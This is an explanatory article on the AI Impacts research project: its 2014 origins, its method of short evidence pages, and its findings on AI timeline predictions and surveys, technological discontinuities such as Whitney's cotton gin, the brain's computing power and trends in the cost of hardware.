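# AI Impacts: evidence on AI timelines, sudden progress and expert opinion since 2014

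## What is AI Impacts, and why was it started in 2014?

AI Impacts is a research project and website about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. Grace was then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The project collects evidence on when machines might match or outdo people at most kinds of work, how suddenly that might happen, and what might follow. It is best known for its repeated survey of AI researchers. By its own account, its other main works include a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology, an estimate of how much computer hardware would equal a human brain, and a record of hardware trends.

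### From charitable causes to AI

In an account written in 2021 or later, AI Impacts traces its origins to an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by "structured arguments and iterative discussion". The causes were broad areas such as global health or the prevention of catastrophes. A structured argument lists its premises separately, so that a critic can dispute one without rejecting the whole argument. Effective altruists, who try to put money and careers wherever they do the most good, call this kind of comparison cause prioritisation, and both founders were working on it in 2014.

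Christiano gave his reasons in an interview with Stafforini, in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*. He thought that a donor's best guess about where to give might well be several times better in ten years than it was then. If so, the donor should either save the money or, better, pay for the research that improves the guess, since total spending on such research was small. He went through three reasons for giving at once. Good done early might compound, but he thought that most charitable benefits soon spread into the wider economy and from then on grow no faster than it does, which is slower than savings grow at interest. Today's problems might disappear, but he expected later ones to matter at least as much. He took more seriously the worry that well-informed donors would multiply and use up the best opportunities. Even so, he pointed out, a group that supplies 0.1% of all giving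 can raise its share by 20% a year for only forty years or so before it supplies everything. (Forty years is a long time to a donor deciding this year, so the arithmetic probably does less to settle the worry than he suggested.)

On 26 March 2014 the two founders, Christiano and Grace, discussed the same subject by email in *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*. Christiano advised starting with small questions that bear on how promising a cause is, and gathering the evidence and expert opinion on each so that other people could use it. He thought few people did this kind of work because most of the benefit goes to others. AI came up only in passing, as one of several subjects on which arguments had already moved effective altruists' money. He expected most of the good from those arguments to come only after somebody had clarified them and made them more robust.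 AI Impacts went on to attempt roughly that work for AI. Christiano also warned that his views on all these questions rested largely on a priori reasoning.

The founders narrowed the project when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations about AI risk. Many decisions, including their own, depended on those considerations, and there seemed to be plenty of useful work to do. AI Impacts says they also gave up the structured arguments at that time because they had found the format fragile, and replaced them with linked reference pages.

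The switch from work on causes in general to work on AI was perhaps less clean than it looks in retrospect, since the two evidently overlapped for a while. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reported the launch of the AI site on 1 September 2014, according to an abstract of *MIRI's September newsletter* (Muehlhauser 2014). Four days later the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Cause prioritization research* (Grace 2014), a short investigation of who was comparing causes and who was paying for it. Grace had talked to eight people for it, with help from the researcher Nick Beckstead.

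### The setting in 2014

In 2014, anyone who wanted to know what informed people expected of AI had to piece it together from blog posts, a few books and the comment threads of LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI risk. LessWrong was losing its main writers, some of them to their own blogs. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and MIRI opened an online reading group for it, which Muehlhauser advertised in the same newsletter. According to the essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was likely depended on the assumption that AI capability would jump suddenly, whereas Christiano and Grace later argued for concern without that assumption. A prominent argument thus depended on a factual question about technological progress, and there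 was no obvious place to look up the facts. New organisations and specialised sites were also appearing. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and a forum for technical research both started in the same year as AI Impacts. In March Grace had interviewed the lead researcher of another new organisation, in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace 2014). His group also planned to try several kinds of project before settling on the most valuable.

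The site took its lasting form a few months later, when MIRI and the founders used a donation given for the purpose to move the old pages to a sturdier platform and improve them. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) announced the change on 11 January. Grace also introduced the project on her own blog, Meteuphoric, in the post *AI Impacts*. She wrote that the basic idea was to take the evidence "kicking around in the world" and the arguments from "various disconnected discussions" and apply both to the big questions about a future with AI. She acknowledged that the site still covered so few questions that it suited only "particularly risk-tolerant or topic-neutral" users of reference works. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, *AI Impacts project*, one reader said the copyright notice at the foot of the site seemed unfriendly. Grace explained that she and Christiano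 were waiving their own rights so that other people could reuse the content much as they reuse Wikipedia's.

Grace and Christiano described public discussion of these issues as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". "Fragmented" fits what they found, since many people had already predicted when human-level AI would arrive, but their predictions still had to be collected. In February 2015 Grace posted a list of existing analyses of the question, which AI Impacts had put together because it seemed natural to start with earlier work. By June, according to posts on AI Impacts, she had gathered the earlier surveys and was working through a collection of individual predictions that MIRI had compiled a couple of years before.

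*AI Impacts*, the Future of Life Institute's project summary for a 2015 grant, makes a stronger version of the complaint, claiming that very little research had been done on when the transition to advanced AI would happen. Grace was the grant's primary investigator, so this is not an outside judgement. Whether it is true depends on what counts as research, because experts had been answering polls about the timing since at least 1972.

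### The questions and the readers

Grace (2015), the opening post of *The AI Impacts Blog*, gives two premises for the project. The first is that the details of AI's arrival matter. It makes a big difference whether people have seven years to prepare or seventy, and whether the transition takes a week or a decade. Software copies of human brains would also call for different preparations than minds built from scratch. The second premise is that existing data and reasoning can improve people's guesses about such details. Researchers can track progress in parts of the field, estimate how much computing hardware a brain is equivalent to, and look at how much faster software improves when more people work on it.

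The project needs both premises, because a forecast that would change nobody's plans is not worth much effort, and a question that no evidence bears on can only be speculated about. Grace defended the first premise again six years later in a podcast episode, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021). She said that if AI is going to improve explosively, people may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen afterwards, whereas a slower change would leave them in a different position. She also had a simpler intuition that someone heading into danger is usually better off seeing what it looks like. The second premise is more open to doubt, and it has to be tested question by question, because a general argument cannot establish it.

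On the site's introductory page, AI Impacts gives these as examples of questions that people can try to answer now:

- What should people believe about when AI will reach various stages of development?
- How fast will AI develop once it is near human level, and how much warning will there be of disruptive change?
- What will human-level AI do to the economy?
- Which technical routes to AI are plausible or likely?
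- Will human-level AI tend to pursue particular goals, and if so, which?
- Can anyone say something meaningful about how choices made today affect outcomes in the long run?

If the answer to the last question is no, the other five lose most of their practical value, because knowing what is coming would not help anyone change it.

None of the six questions can be answered directly, so Grace proposed breaking each into smaller questions until she reached some that evidence could settle. The example in her opening post starts with whether AI will pass human level in a spurt or by small steps. That leads to whether AI software often improves in spurts, then to when technologies in general do, and finally to why explosives improved in a spurt when nuclear weapons arrived. By 2021, the chain had led the project to ask whether fairly good cotton gins, the machines that separate cotton fibre from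 seed, had existed just before Eli Whitney's.

AI Impacts names three groups of intended readers: researchers whose work relates to AI, philanthropists who fund such research, and policy-makers whose decisions depend on what they expect of AI. The founders hoped that more credible views would help these people estimate what society gains from investment in AI, find neglected areas of research and make better policy. It is less clear how well research on small questions serves them. Grace told Filan that a finding about cotton gins is hard for others to use unless they are working on the large questions and have time to fit it into that work. A funder or an official is more likely to want answers to the large questions, which take the longest to reach.

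### Timelines, takeoff and base rates

*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. AI Impacts summarises a 1972 poll of 67 experts in AI and computer science, which it calls the Michie survey. About a third of respondents thought that machines would match human intelligence in 20 years, about a third said 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. Such estimates are clear only if the level of capability is clear. People often object that "human-level AI" is a meaningless or misleading term. In a February 2015 post on AI Impacts, Grace conceded that they had a point, and in the title she used a clumsier but more exact phrase, "At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI". The cost matters because a machine that does a job for a thousand times a worker's wage will not replace many workers.

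*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. Grace opens *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) by asking how long it will take to get from AI as capable as an ordinary person to AI as capable as Einstein. Some people expect almost no gap. Grace's usual counterexample is chess. She told Filan that chess programs started at about amateur level and then took something like fifty years to become superhuman.

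Those who expect a fast takeoff often have in mind an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research, make themselves better at it, and so speed up the next round. Davey (2017), in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, reports Grace's reply. She accepted that such a feedback loop was possible but not that it could run at just any speed, because intelligent beings already do AI research and one can look at how much improvement a year of their effort buys. That evidence is indirect, as she allowed, since nobody has yet observed research by machines as good at it as people are. (She was speaking in 2017.)

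A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, which serves as a starting estimate for a new one. Grace found that big jumps were fairly rare in past technologies, and she told Davey that a big jump should therefore not be the default expectation for AI either. But AI may not be comparable, because algorithms need no factories and could in principle improve as fast as someone can have a lucky idea. Grace told Filan that her approach was to check both whether technologies in general make huge jumps and whether something about AI would make it more prone to them. She looked beyond AI partly because there are many more cases outside it. She also said that her background in human ecology and philosophy left her less well equipped for projects deep inside machine learning, which was one reason the project tended towards history.

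## How does an AI Impacts page turn evidence into an answer?

AI Impacts publishes much of its research as short reference pages, each of which answers one question. Grace told Filan that each page starts with a takeaway and the rest of the page supports it, so a reader can use the takeaway and stop there. The design grew out of structured arguments that she and Christiano had been writing in Workflowy, a program for nested bulleted lists. They put each claim above the claims that supported it, but Grace found the lists hard to write and annoying to look at. On the website, each claim has its own page, with the support written in ordinary prose below it.

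AI Impacts also promises on its introductory page to keep the pages "continuously revised in light of outstanding disagreements" and to mention those disagreements explicitly, which is a lot of work for a few people to keep up.

### A specimen page: Whitney's cotton gin

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) is a good page to start with because it requires no knowledge of AI. The page lists its publication date (7 February 2020) and last update (26 May 2020) under the title, followed by a summary of the answer. Whitney's gin of 1793 was a *discontinuity* of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measured trend well ahead of where past progress would have put it. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to get there. The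 page is part of a wider study of discontinuities. The summary also includes a more tentative judgement that the gin probably did not cause a large jump in cost-effectiveness.

AI Impacts measured pounds of cotton per person per day because nobody has good figures for what growers presumably cared about, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. It notes that this measure leaves out the price of the machine, the skill it required, the animals or water that drove it, the injuries it caused and the quality of the fibre. These omissions are important. Joseph Eve's powered gin of 1788, for example, cleaned far more cotton per worker than a foot-driven gin, but it cost so much that many farms still used foot gins in the 1860s.

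Most of the data are second-hand or third-hand claims about the 1700s, many from the historian Angela Lakwete's book *Inventing the Cotton Gin*. The researchers marked each claim as credible or not, and they acknowledge that some of these judgments may well be wrong. They rejected Whitney's own claim, which works out to 1,250 pounds per worker per day, because estimates for slightly later gins are below 400 pounds.

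The calculation assumes that output grew at a steady percentage rate, with one change of rate. On that basis, an improved version of Whitney's gin, from about 1795, was 23 years ahead of the trend. There was no credible figure for the original machine, so AI Impacts set upper and lower limits. If the original had been as good as the improved version, the same output would have arrived two years earlier, 25 years ahead of the trend. If it had accounted for only half the progress since Eve's gin, it would still have been 13 years ahead. AI Impacts therefore gives the range as "10 to 25" years.

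The answer depends heavily on which earlier growth rate is used. In these data, output grew by around 0.05% a year before the foot gin of 1747 and by around 4% a year afterwards, and AI Impacts measured Whitney's gin against the faster rate. At the slower rate, the same gain would equal well over a thousand years of progress, by rough arithmetic. The faster rate is the natural choice because it is more recent, but very few data points support it, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The foot gin and Eve's gin each look like jumps of more than a thousand years in its data, and it warns that both may be artefacts of missing records.

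AI Impacts had no data series for cost-effectiveness, so it relied on indirect evidence. Almost every plantation had one of the new gins by 1800, which suggests a large improvement. But the foot gin survived for another sixty years, and American cotton production was already rising steeply before 1793. Lakwete argues for continuity, though AI Impacts notes that she may mean something different by the word. The researchers also looked at an 1879 report on trials of gins for Indian cotton, found little useful evidence in it, and said so on the page.

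The sources range from Lakwete's prize-winning history to Wikipedia and History.com. About thirty footnotes quote the passages behind the claims, and links lead to the spreadsheets, sometimes with the name of the tab that holds the calculation. A reader who doubts the 23-year figure can therefore find the inputs and change them.

### Sixty-five predictions of human-level AI

Some of the site's first pages, from 2015, cover past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) explains how these pages fit together. The top page is about how much such predictions are worth as evidence. The pages below it summarise the surveys, the written analyses and the likely biases, and the pages below those each cover a single poll or book.

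The individual predictions come from a collection that MIRI commissioned from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala sorted and analysed it in a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers then edited the collection. They removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to concern general AI, and they added a few predictions they knew of. The collection shrank from 95 entries to 65. The deleted entries remain on a separate sheet, most of them with a reason.

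To compare forecasts phrased in different ways, the researchers recorded the first year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the last year by which they implied it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both measures, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. The median was 2037 for the first measure and 2033 for the second. The first measure tends to be late because someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000, even if they expect it sooner.

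The researchers then compared how long people expected to wait for AI in predictions from before 2000 and in later ones. The two sets were similar. The share of people expecting AI within a given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the correlation between the date of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13. The exception was a group of six predictions from before 1980, which all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity is not very surprising. They are weak evidence for the familiar joke that human-level AI is always the same distance away.

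These data gave little support to the popular Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. If so, older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and expected wait was close to zero (-0.017).

### The mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala had concluded from the original 95 entries that predictions by AI experts were indistinguishable from those by non-experts, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about the timing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Eight columns in the published data recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", but the data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The "expert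 authority" column was marked for 62 entries and not for the other 33, matching the 62 experts and 33 non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala claimed to have compared.

The mark apparently covered experts who offered only their intuition, together with non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a "non-expert". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared in both groups, because each had made several predictions in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert in AI, while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did not. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the mark correlated with expertise to some extent, but she thought the result was little evidence about experts.

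Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, called the mistake embarrassing, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available. Grace could not remember exactly how she had noticed the mistake. In a comment under her own post, she guessed that she had wanted to rerun the comparison on the edited data and could not find the column for it.

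Grace wrote that classifying everyone properly and repeating the analysis looked straightforward, but that AI Impacts had no time to do it. She published anyway so that nobody would keep relying on the old result. As the best available substitute, she pointed to an existing AI Impacts division that separates artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, who try to build a general mind directly, from other AI researchers, futurists and everybody else. Among predictions made since 2000, the AI Impacts medians were 2033 for 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for 6 futurists and 2101 for 6 others.

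Grace's post included a new analysis by Armstrong. He found that 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for the last group. He called the data "incredibly sparse". The collection included only thirteen AGI researchers, so 54% is seven people. He still thought that every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years away, which is a weaker form of one of the 2012 paper's better-known claims.

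The groups do seem to differ, but the difference cannot show which of them is right. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, an index of pages on the subject, gives the project's view that AI experts probably underestimate the time remaining, perhaps by decades, and that AGI experts do so even more. AI Impacts reasons that people who think AI is near are more likely to work on it, and that people are generally too optimistic about their own projects. Both effects are plausible, but people who work closest to the problem may also know the most about it, as AI Impacts concedes elsewhere, and the gap between the groups would look the same either way. Any estimate of the bias therefore depends on an assumption about which group is mistaken.

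### The surveys before 2016

Another weakness of individual predictions is that they come from people who chose to speak up. Surveys at least ask people who had not volunteered a view. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) originally gathered twelve surveys, eleven of which are in the table below. The figures for the most cited researchers and the number of answers at AI@50 (a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary) come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

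| Survey | Year | Who answered | Number | What it asked for | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | A prediction | 2022 |
| Bainbridge | 2005 | Technology experts | 26 | A prediction | 2085 |
| AI@50 | 2006 | Conference participants | 123 | The earliest date | After 2056 |
| Klein | 2007 | Readers of a blog | 888 | A prediction | 2030–2050 |
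| AGI-09 | 2009 | AGI conference participants | 21 | Year of 50% chance | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence | 2011 | Participants at a conference on AGI's impacts | 35 | Year of 50% chance | 2050 |
| Kruel | 2011–12 | AGI and other AI researchers | 37 | Year of 50% chance | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012 | AGI conference participants | 72 | Year of 50% chance | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012 | Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 | Year of 50% chance | 2048 |
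| Müller and Bostrom | 2013 | Greek AI researchers | 26 | Year of 50% chance | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2013 | Most cited AI researchers | 29 | Year of 50% chance | 2050 |

AI Impacts summarized the seven groups that gave probabilities by saying that their median estimates fell between 2035 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and in the 2020s for a 10% chance. The estimates agree partly because the summary combines answers that used different definitions of human-level AI. AGI-09 asked about passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Kruel asked about a machine roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Müller and Bostrom asked about one that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts lists the exact wordings further down the page and warns that several of the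 groups probably contain too many enthusiasts.

Müller and Bostrom's poll was the most careful of these. They invited 549 people and counted 170 responses, or 31%. The combined medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise the mean. The median and mean for a 50% chance both exclude the 4.1% who thought the chance would never reach 50%. The combined median of 2040 also depends a good deal on who responded. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

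In the twelfth survey, the economist Robin Hanson instead informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. A field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years would need two hundred years to cover all of it at that rate, so these answers imply far later dates than any in the table. AI Impacts liked the idea of asking experts about progress they had seen themselves. It asked similar questions in its own 2016 survey of AI researchers, the first in the ESPAI series, and on a first look the answers did not imply such long waits.

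The oldest poll, taken in 1972 and described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, changed the picture most. Its respondents split roughly evenly between estimates of 20 years, 50 years and longer. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) contrasted this result with the common belief that early AI forecasts were absurdly hopeful. The median estimate in 1972 was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost every survey since. Grace acknowledged that the poll offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50.

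Grace considered whether Michie's respondents were unusual, and replied that they outnumbered all other early forecasters combined, since the original MIRI collection held only eleven other predictions from before 1980. That answers the objection for the early 1970s but not for the decade before. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quoted a claim in a review of past forecasts updated in September 2016 that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Grace had allowed for extreme optimism in the very early days, and the two accounts are consistent if the field's founders were wildly hopeful and their colleagues had become less optimistic by 1972.

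She also compared the surveys with the public statements. People in the surveys seemed to give later dates than similar people who had volunteered a prediction, by about a decade according to AI Impacts. Of the seven comparisons behind that figure, three had later survey dates, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one had a survey date 2 years earlier, and three had survey dates within the range of the statements. If people with startling views are keener to publish them, survey dates should be later, but the data probably don't support an estimate as precise as a decade.

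### What the method gains and what it costs

The best argument for these pages is that other people can check them and build on them. The Armstrong and Sotala episode is an example of such checking, and AI Impacts' own pages need it too. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the medians for the most cited researchers as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all four groups combined. The published paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the most cited researchers. Somebody seems to have copied the wrong row, which makes the even-odds date ten years too early for the group whose opinion many readers would value most. The summary range of 2035 to 2050 isn't affected. Anyone who follows the link to the paper can find the error, but it was still there when AI Impacts retired that version of the surveys page.

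Other researchers did reuse the work. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) acknowledged in a report on AI timelines that it relied heavily on what Grace and Christiano had published. The background section of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a survey of machine learning researchers, repeats AI Impacts' count of "around 1,300 public predictions" of human-level AI, "of varying levels of quality". The sample sizes that AI Impacts listed for surveys up to 2013, plus the 65 individual statements, add up to about that number. If the count came from there, about two thirds of it is Klein's 888 blog readers, so citing it without the AI Impacts page can make it seem like much more evidence than it is.

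AI Impacts has updated its pages unevenly. The 2015 page on surveys now has a banner that marks it as out of date and directs readers to a newer version on a separate wiki. AI Impacts has added surveys up to 2023 to that version, but an old sentence below them still dates all the surveys except the 2016 one to between 2009 and 2012. The researchers warn that the predictions dataset may no longer match its description, and they say they welcome suggestions but will not address all of them. Some of the updates do help the reader. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, revised in November 2020, puts its main claim in the past tense and dates it to 2015.

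Grace defended this kind of rough work to Filan. She said that many useful facts could be found with a rough calculation, and that nobody is using them. Once somebody has done the calculation, she said, it often makes sense to move on and return only if the answer matters enough to need a more precise number. Her impression was that academic research starts with a good method and looks for questions to fit it, whereas AI Impacts starts with the question and often has to use a bad method because no good one exists. Filan, an academic researcher at the time, partly agreed. He said peer reviewers check how well a paper answers its question, but not how much the world gains from the answer. However, he added that his own quick blog posts were worse than his papers, and that one of them had just drawn criticism he thought justified.

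A project that starts from questions has to choose the right ones, and citations can't show that it did. According to Grace, the AI Impacts staff listed every project they had thought of in a spreadsheet, scored each by intuition for its usefulness and their ability to do it, and debated the ones they disagreed about. They also considered obligations and funders' wishes. Grace judged importance mainly by how much an answer might change the staff's considered views on the large questions, so the choice of evidence depends on opinions formed before that evidence was gathered. That may be unavoidable, but a reader who disagrees with the staff about what matters can accept every page and still find the collection lopsided.

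Grace had already conceded in the same interview that findings about things like cotton gins are hard for other people to use, but she said that an empirical fact at least doesn't require anyone to trust her judgement. Readers have no particular reason to share her overall opinion on AI, but they can fit what happened with cotton gins into whatever views they already hold. She valued lists of arguments for the same reason, and the page that other people had singled out to her as useful was a list of arguments on whether AI progress will speed up sharply near human level. Getting from the facts to the large questions was harder, and she admitted that the site still lacked many of the top-level pages needed to make sense of the ones below.

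## What did it find about the price of computing and the power of the brain?

Forecasters have long used hardware to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Computers have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, so anyone who can estimate how much computing the brain does can work out what equivalent hardware costs today and when that cost will fall to a worker's wage. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom among the people who had already tried this.

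If computing prices fall tenfold every four years and hardware as powerful as the brain costs a thousand times too much, the wait is three tenfold falls, or twelve years. The answer depends on the brain's computing power, today's price of computing and how fast that price falls, and AI Impacts worked on all three. It also depends on whether someone has suitable software by the time the hardware is cheap, which can't be predicted from price data.

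### The brain measured in TEPS

Computer speed is usually measured in *FLOPS*, or floating-point operations per second, the number of arithmetic operations a computer can do each second on numbers with fractional parts. A large computer also has to move data between its parts, and in big problems this often takes longer than the arithmetic. *TEPS*, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer moves data. In the test, a computer gets a huge random network of points and links, starts at one point and works outwards to every point it can reach. Its score is the number of links, or edges, it follows each second.

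A brain can't take this test, but it is also a network. Neurons (nerve cells) send each other signals called spikes across junctions called synapses. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge, which gives:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) × (0.1 to 2)

= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴

The estimate for the brain is 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The best computer in the November 2014 rankings, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached just under 24 trillion, slightly more than the low estimate and about 1/27 of the high one. AI Impacts' summary describes the brain as within a factor of ten of existing supercomputers, which is true only for the lower part of the range.

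AI Impacts put the price of a billion TEPS at about $0.26 an hour. At that price, matching the brain would cost about $4,700 an hour on the low estimate of 18,000 billion TEPS, and about $170,000 an hour on the high estimate of 640,000 billion. Supercomputers at the time cost roughly $2,000 to $40,000 an hour when spread over three years, so people were already paying prices in the range of the low estimate. To compete with a person who costs $100 an hour, the price had to fall by a factor of 47 on the low estimate and 1,700 on the high one. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS became ten times cheaper about every four years, though it was "fairly unsure" of that rate. If the guess was right, the price would reach $100 an hour in about seven to thirteen years, between 2022 and 2028.

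Nearly all the spread comes from the firing rate. The high figure for spikes per second is twenty times the low one, while the two figures for synapses differ by less than a factor of two. A better measurement of how often neurons fire would therefore narrow the estimate far more than a better count of synapses.

Several other assumptions could shift the whole range without showing up in its width:

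- Neurons that fire often may have more or fewer synapses than average, in which case the average rate for neurons is the wrong one to use.
- A spike may carry more information than a traversed edge, because its exact timing may matter. One of the researchers expected this to change the answer by less than a factor of two.
- The count leaves out any communication inside a neuron.
- The networks have different shapes. A neuron has about 3,600 to 6,400 connections, while a point in the test network has 32. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, since the work depends mostly on the number of links.

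AI Impacts chose communication partly because it is easier to measure than computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, whereas nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so it isn't clear what would count as one operation. The researchers also suspected that communication is what limits the brain. They estimated that at least 10% of its energy goes on sending signals, and large computers doing similar work tend to be limited by communication too. This is suggestive, but they noted that a machine with a different design could have a different limit. Probably the best reason to make this estimate is that it is fairly independent of the earlier ones.

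### The estimates in FLOPS

The earlier estimates needed checking because they differ enormously. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, first published in 2015, surveys other people's estimates of the computing power needed to replicate what matters in the brain. They range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, so the highest is ten thousand trillion times the lowest. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the hardware for the highest estimate would become affordable 64 years after the hardware for the lowest.

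Much of the disagreement is about how closely a machine has to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a simulation of neurons that send spikes, 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ for one that also follows their chemistry. The engineer Eric Drexler instead compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would more than match the brain's basic capacity. He was estimating the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, whereas a simulation may include much detail that those tasks don't require. A reader made the same objection in a comment on AI Impacts' survey, pointing out that simulating a few molecules takes a powerful computer even though the molecules compute almost nothing.

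AI Impacts converted its own TEPS estimate into FLOPS for comparison. Across eight supercomputers, the ratio was a little under two billion TEPS per trillion FLOPS. If brains have the same ratio, the estimate comes to between 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, above Drexler's figure and below the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three. This range is much narrower than the survey's, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio holds for brains. It also acknowledged that it had not studied the brain's FLOPS in detail, and that some of the survey's estimates did not look credible.

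### How quickly computing became cheaper

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four collections of data on the long-run trend. The economist William Nordhaus found that performance per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's data, which extended an older series to 2014, showed the same rate. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, a tenfold increase took 5.6 years for instructions per second and 7.7 years for FLOPS. The Nordhaus and Muehlhauser figures are not fully independent, because both come largely from Moravec.

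AI Impacts called the fourth source, a Wikipedia table, dubious. Its researchers spent about half an hour trying to confirm the table's 2015 price and failed. All four sources still gave a tenfold gain every 3.5 to 4 years for recent decades, so AI Impacts used "ten times every four years" as its headline figure for the previous quarter-century.

Because a 25-year trend can hide a change in the last five years, AI Impacts checked recent prices in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). It looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that also suit machine learning and were then the cheapest source of FLOPS. It used manufacturers' specifications and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia, and old copies of price lists from Passmark, a site that tests hardware. To limit the effect of unusual bargains, it tracked the 95th percentile of performance per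 dollar in Passmark's lists rather than the highest value.

Measured by specifications, progress was tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and measured by Passmark's own test, it was tenfold every 12 years. Both rates are much slower than the long-run rate, though neither slowed further between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts said its researchers had repeatedly run a calculation, got an unbelievable answer and looked for the mistake. They warned that the remaining errors were therefore "likely to be biased toward giving results that we find believable".

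AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, is more thorough. Bergal used 38,138 inflation-adjusted prices for 352 GPUs and separated three kinds of FLOPS. *Single precision* stores each number in 32 bits. *Half precision* uses 16, which is less exact but good enough for much of machine learning. A *fused multiply-add* multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, and the chipmaker Nvidia had recently begun to include special circuits for it. Bergal estimated that the price per FLOPS was falling tenfold in about 17 years for single precision, 10 years for half precision and 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds.

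The same chips therefore show a slow or a fast trend depending on which operations are measured. AI Impacts suggested that the faster rates might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to the operations that machine learning uses. That can't continue forever, because space on a chip is limited. But someone forecasting AI presumably cares about the operations that AI uses, so the 17-year figure was already the least relevant of the three.

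The data also had weaknesses. The prices effectively came from one source, which covered online shops but not the bulk deals that large companies make. A boom in cryptocurrency mining had also pushed up GPU prices in 2017. AI Impacts argued that this hadn't distorted the trends, but one of its checks contains an error. It reports that half-precision prices were falling by 14% a year before the boom and were on course to fall tenfold in about 8 years, but at that rate a tenfold fall would take about 15 years. In support of the data, the researchers offered $20 in a popular Facebook group to anyone who could find a GPU cheaper than their best single-precision price, and nobody claimed it.

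### Newer price data

Later work found faster progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOPS per dollar rose tenfold in about 8 years, and in just under 10 years for the top GPUs.

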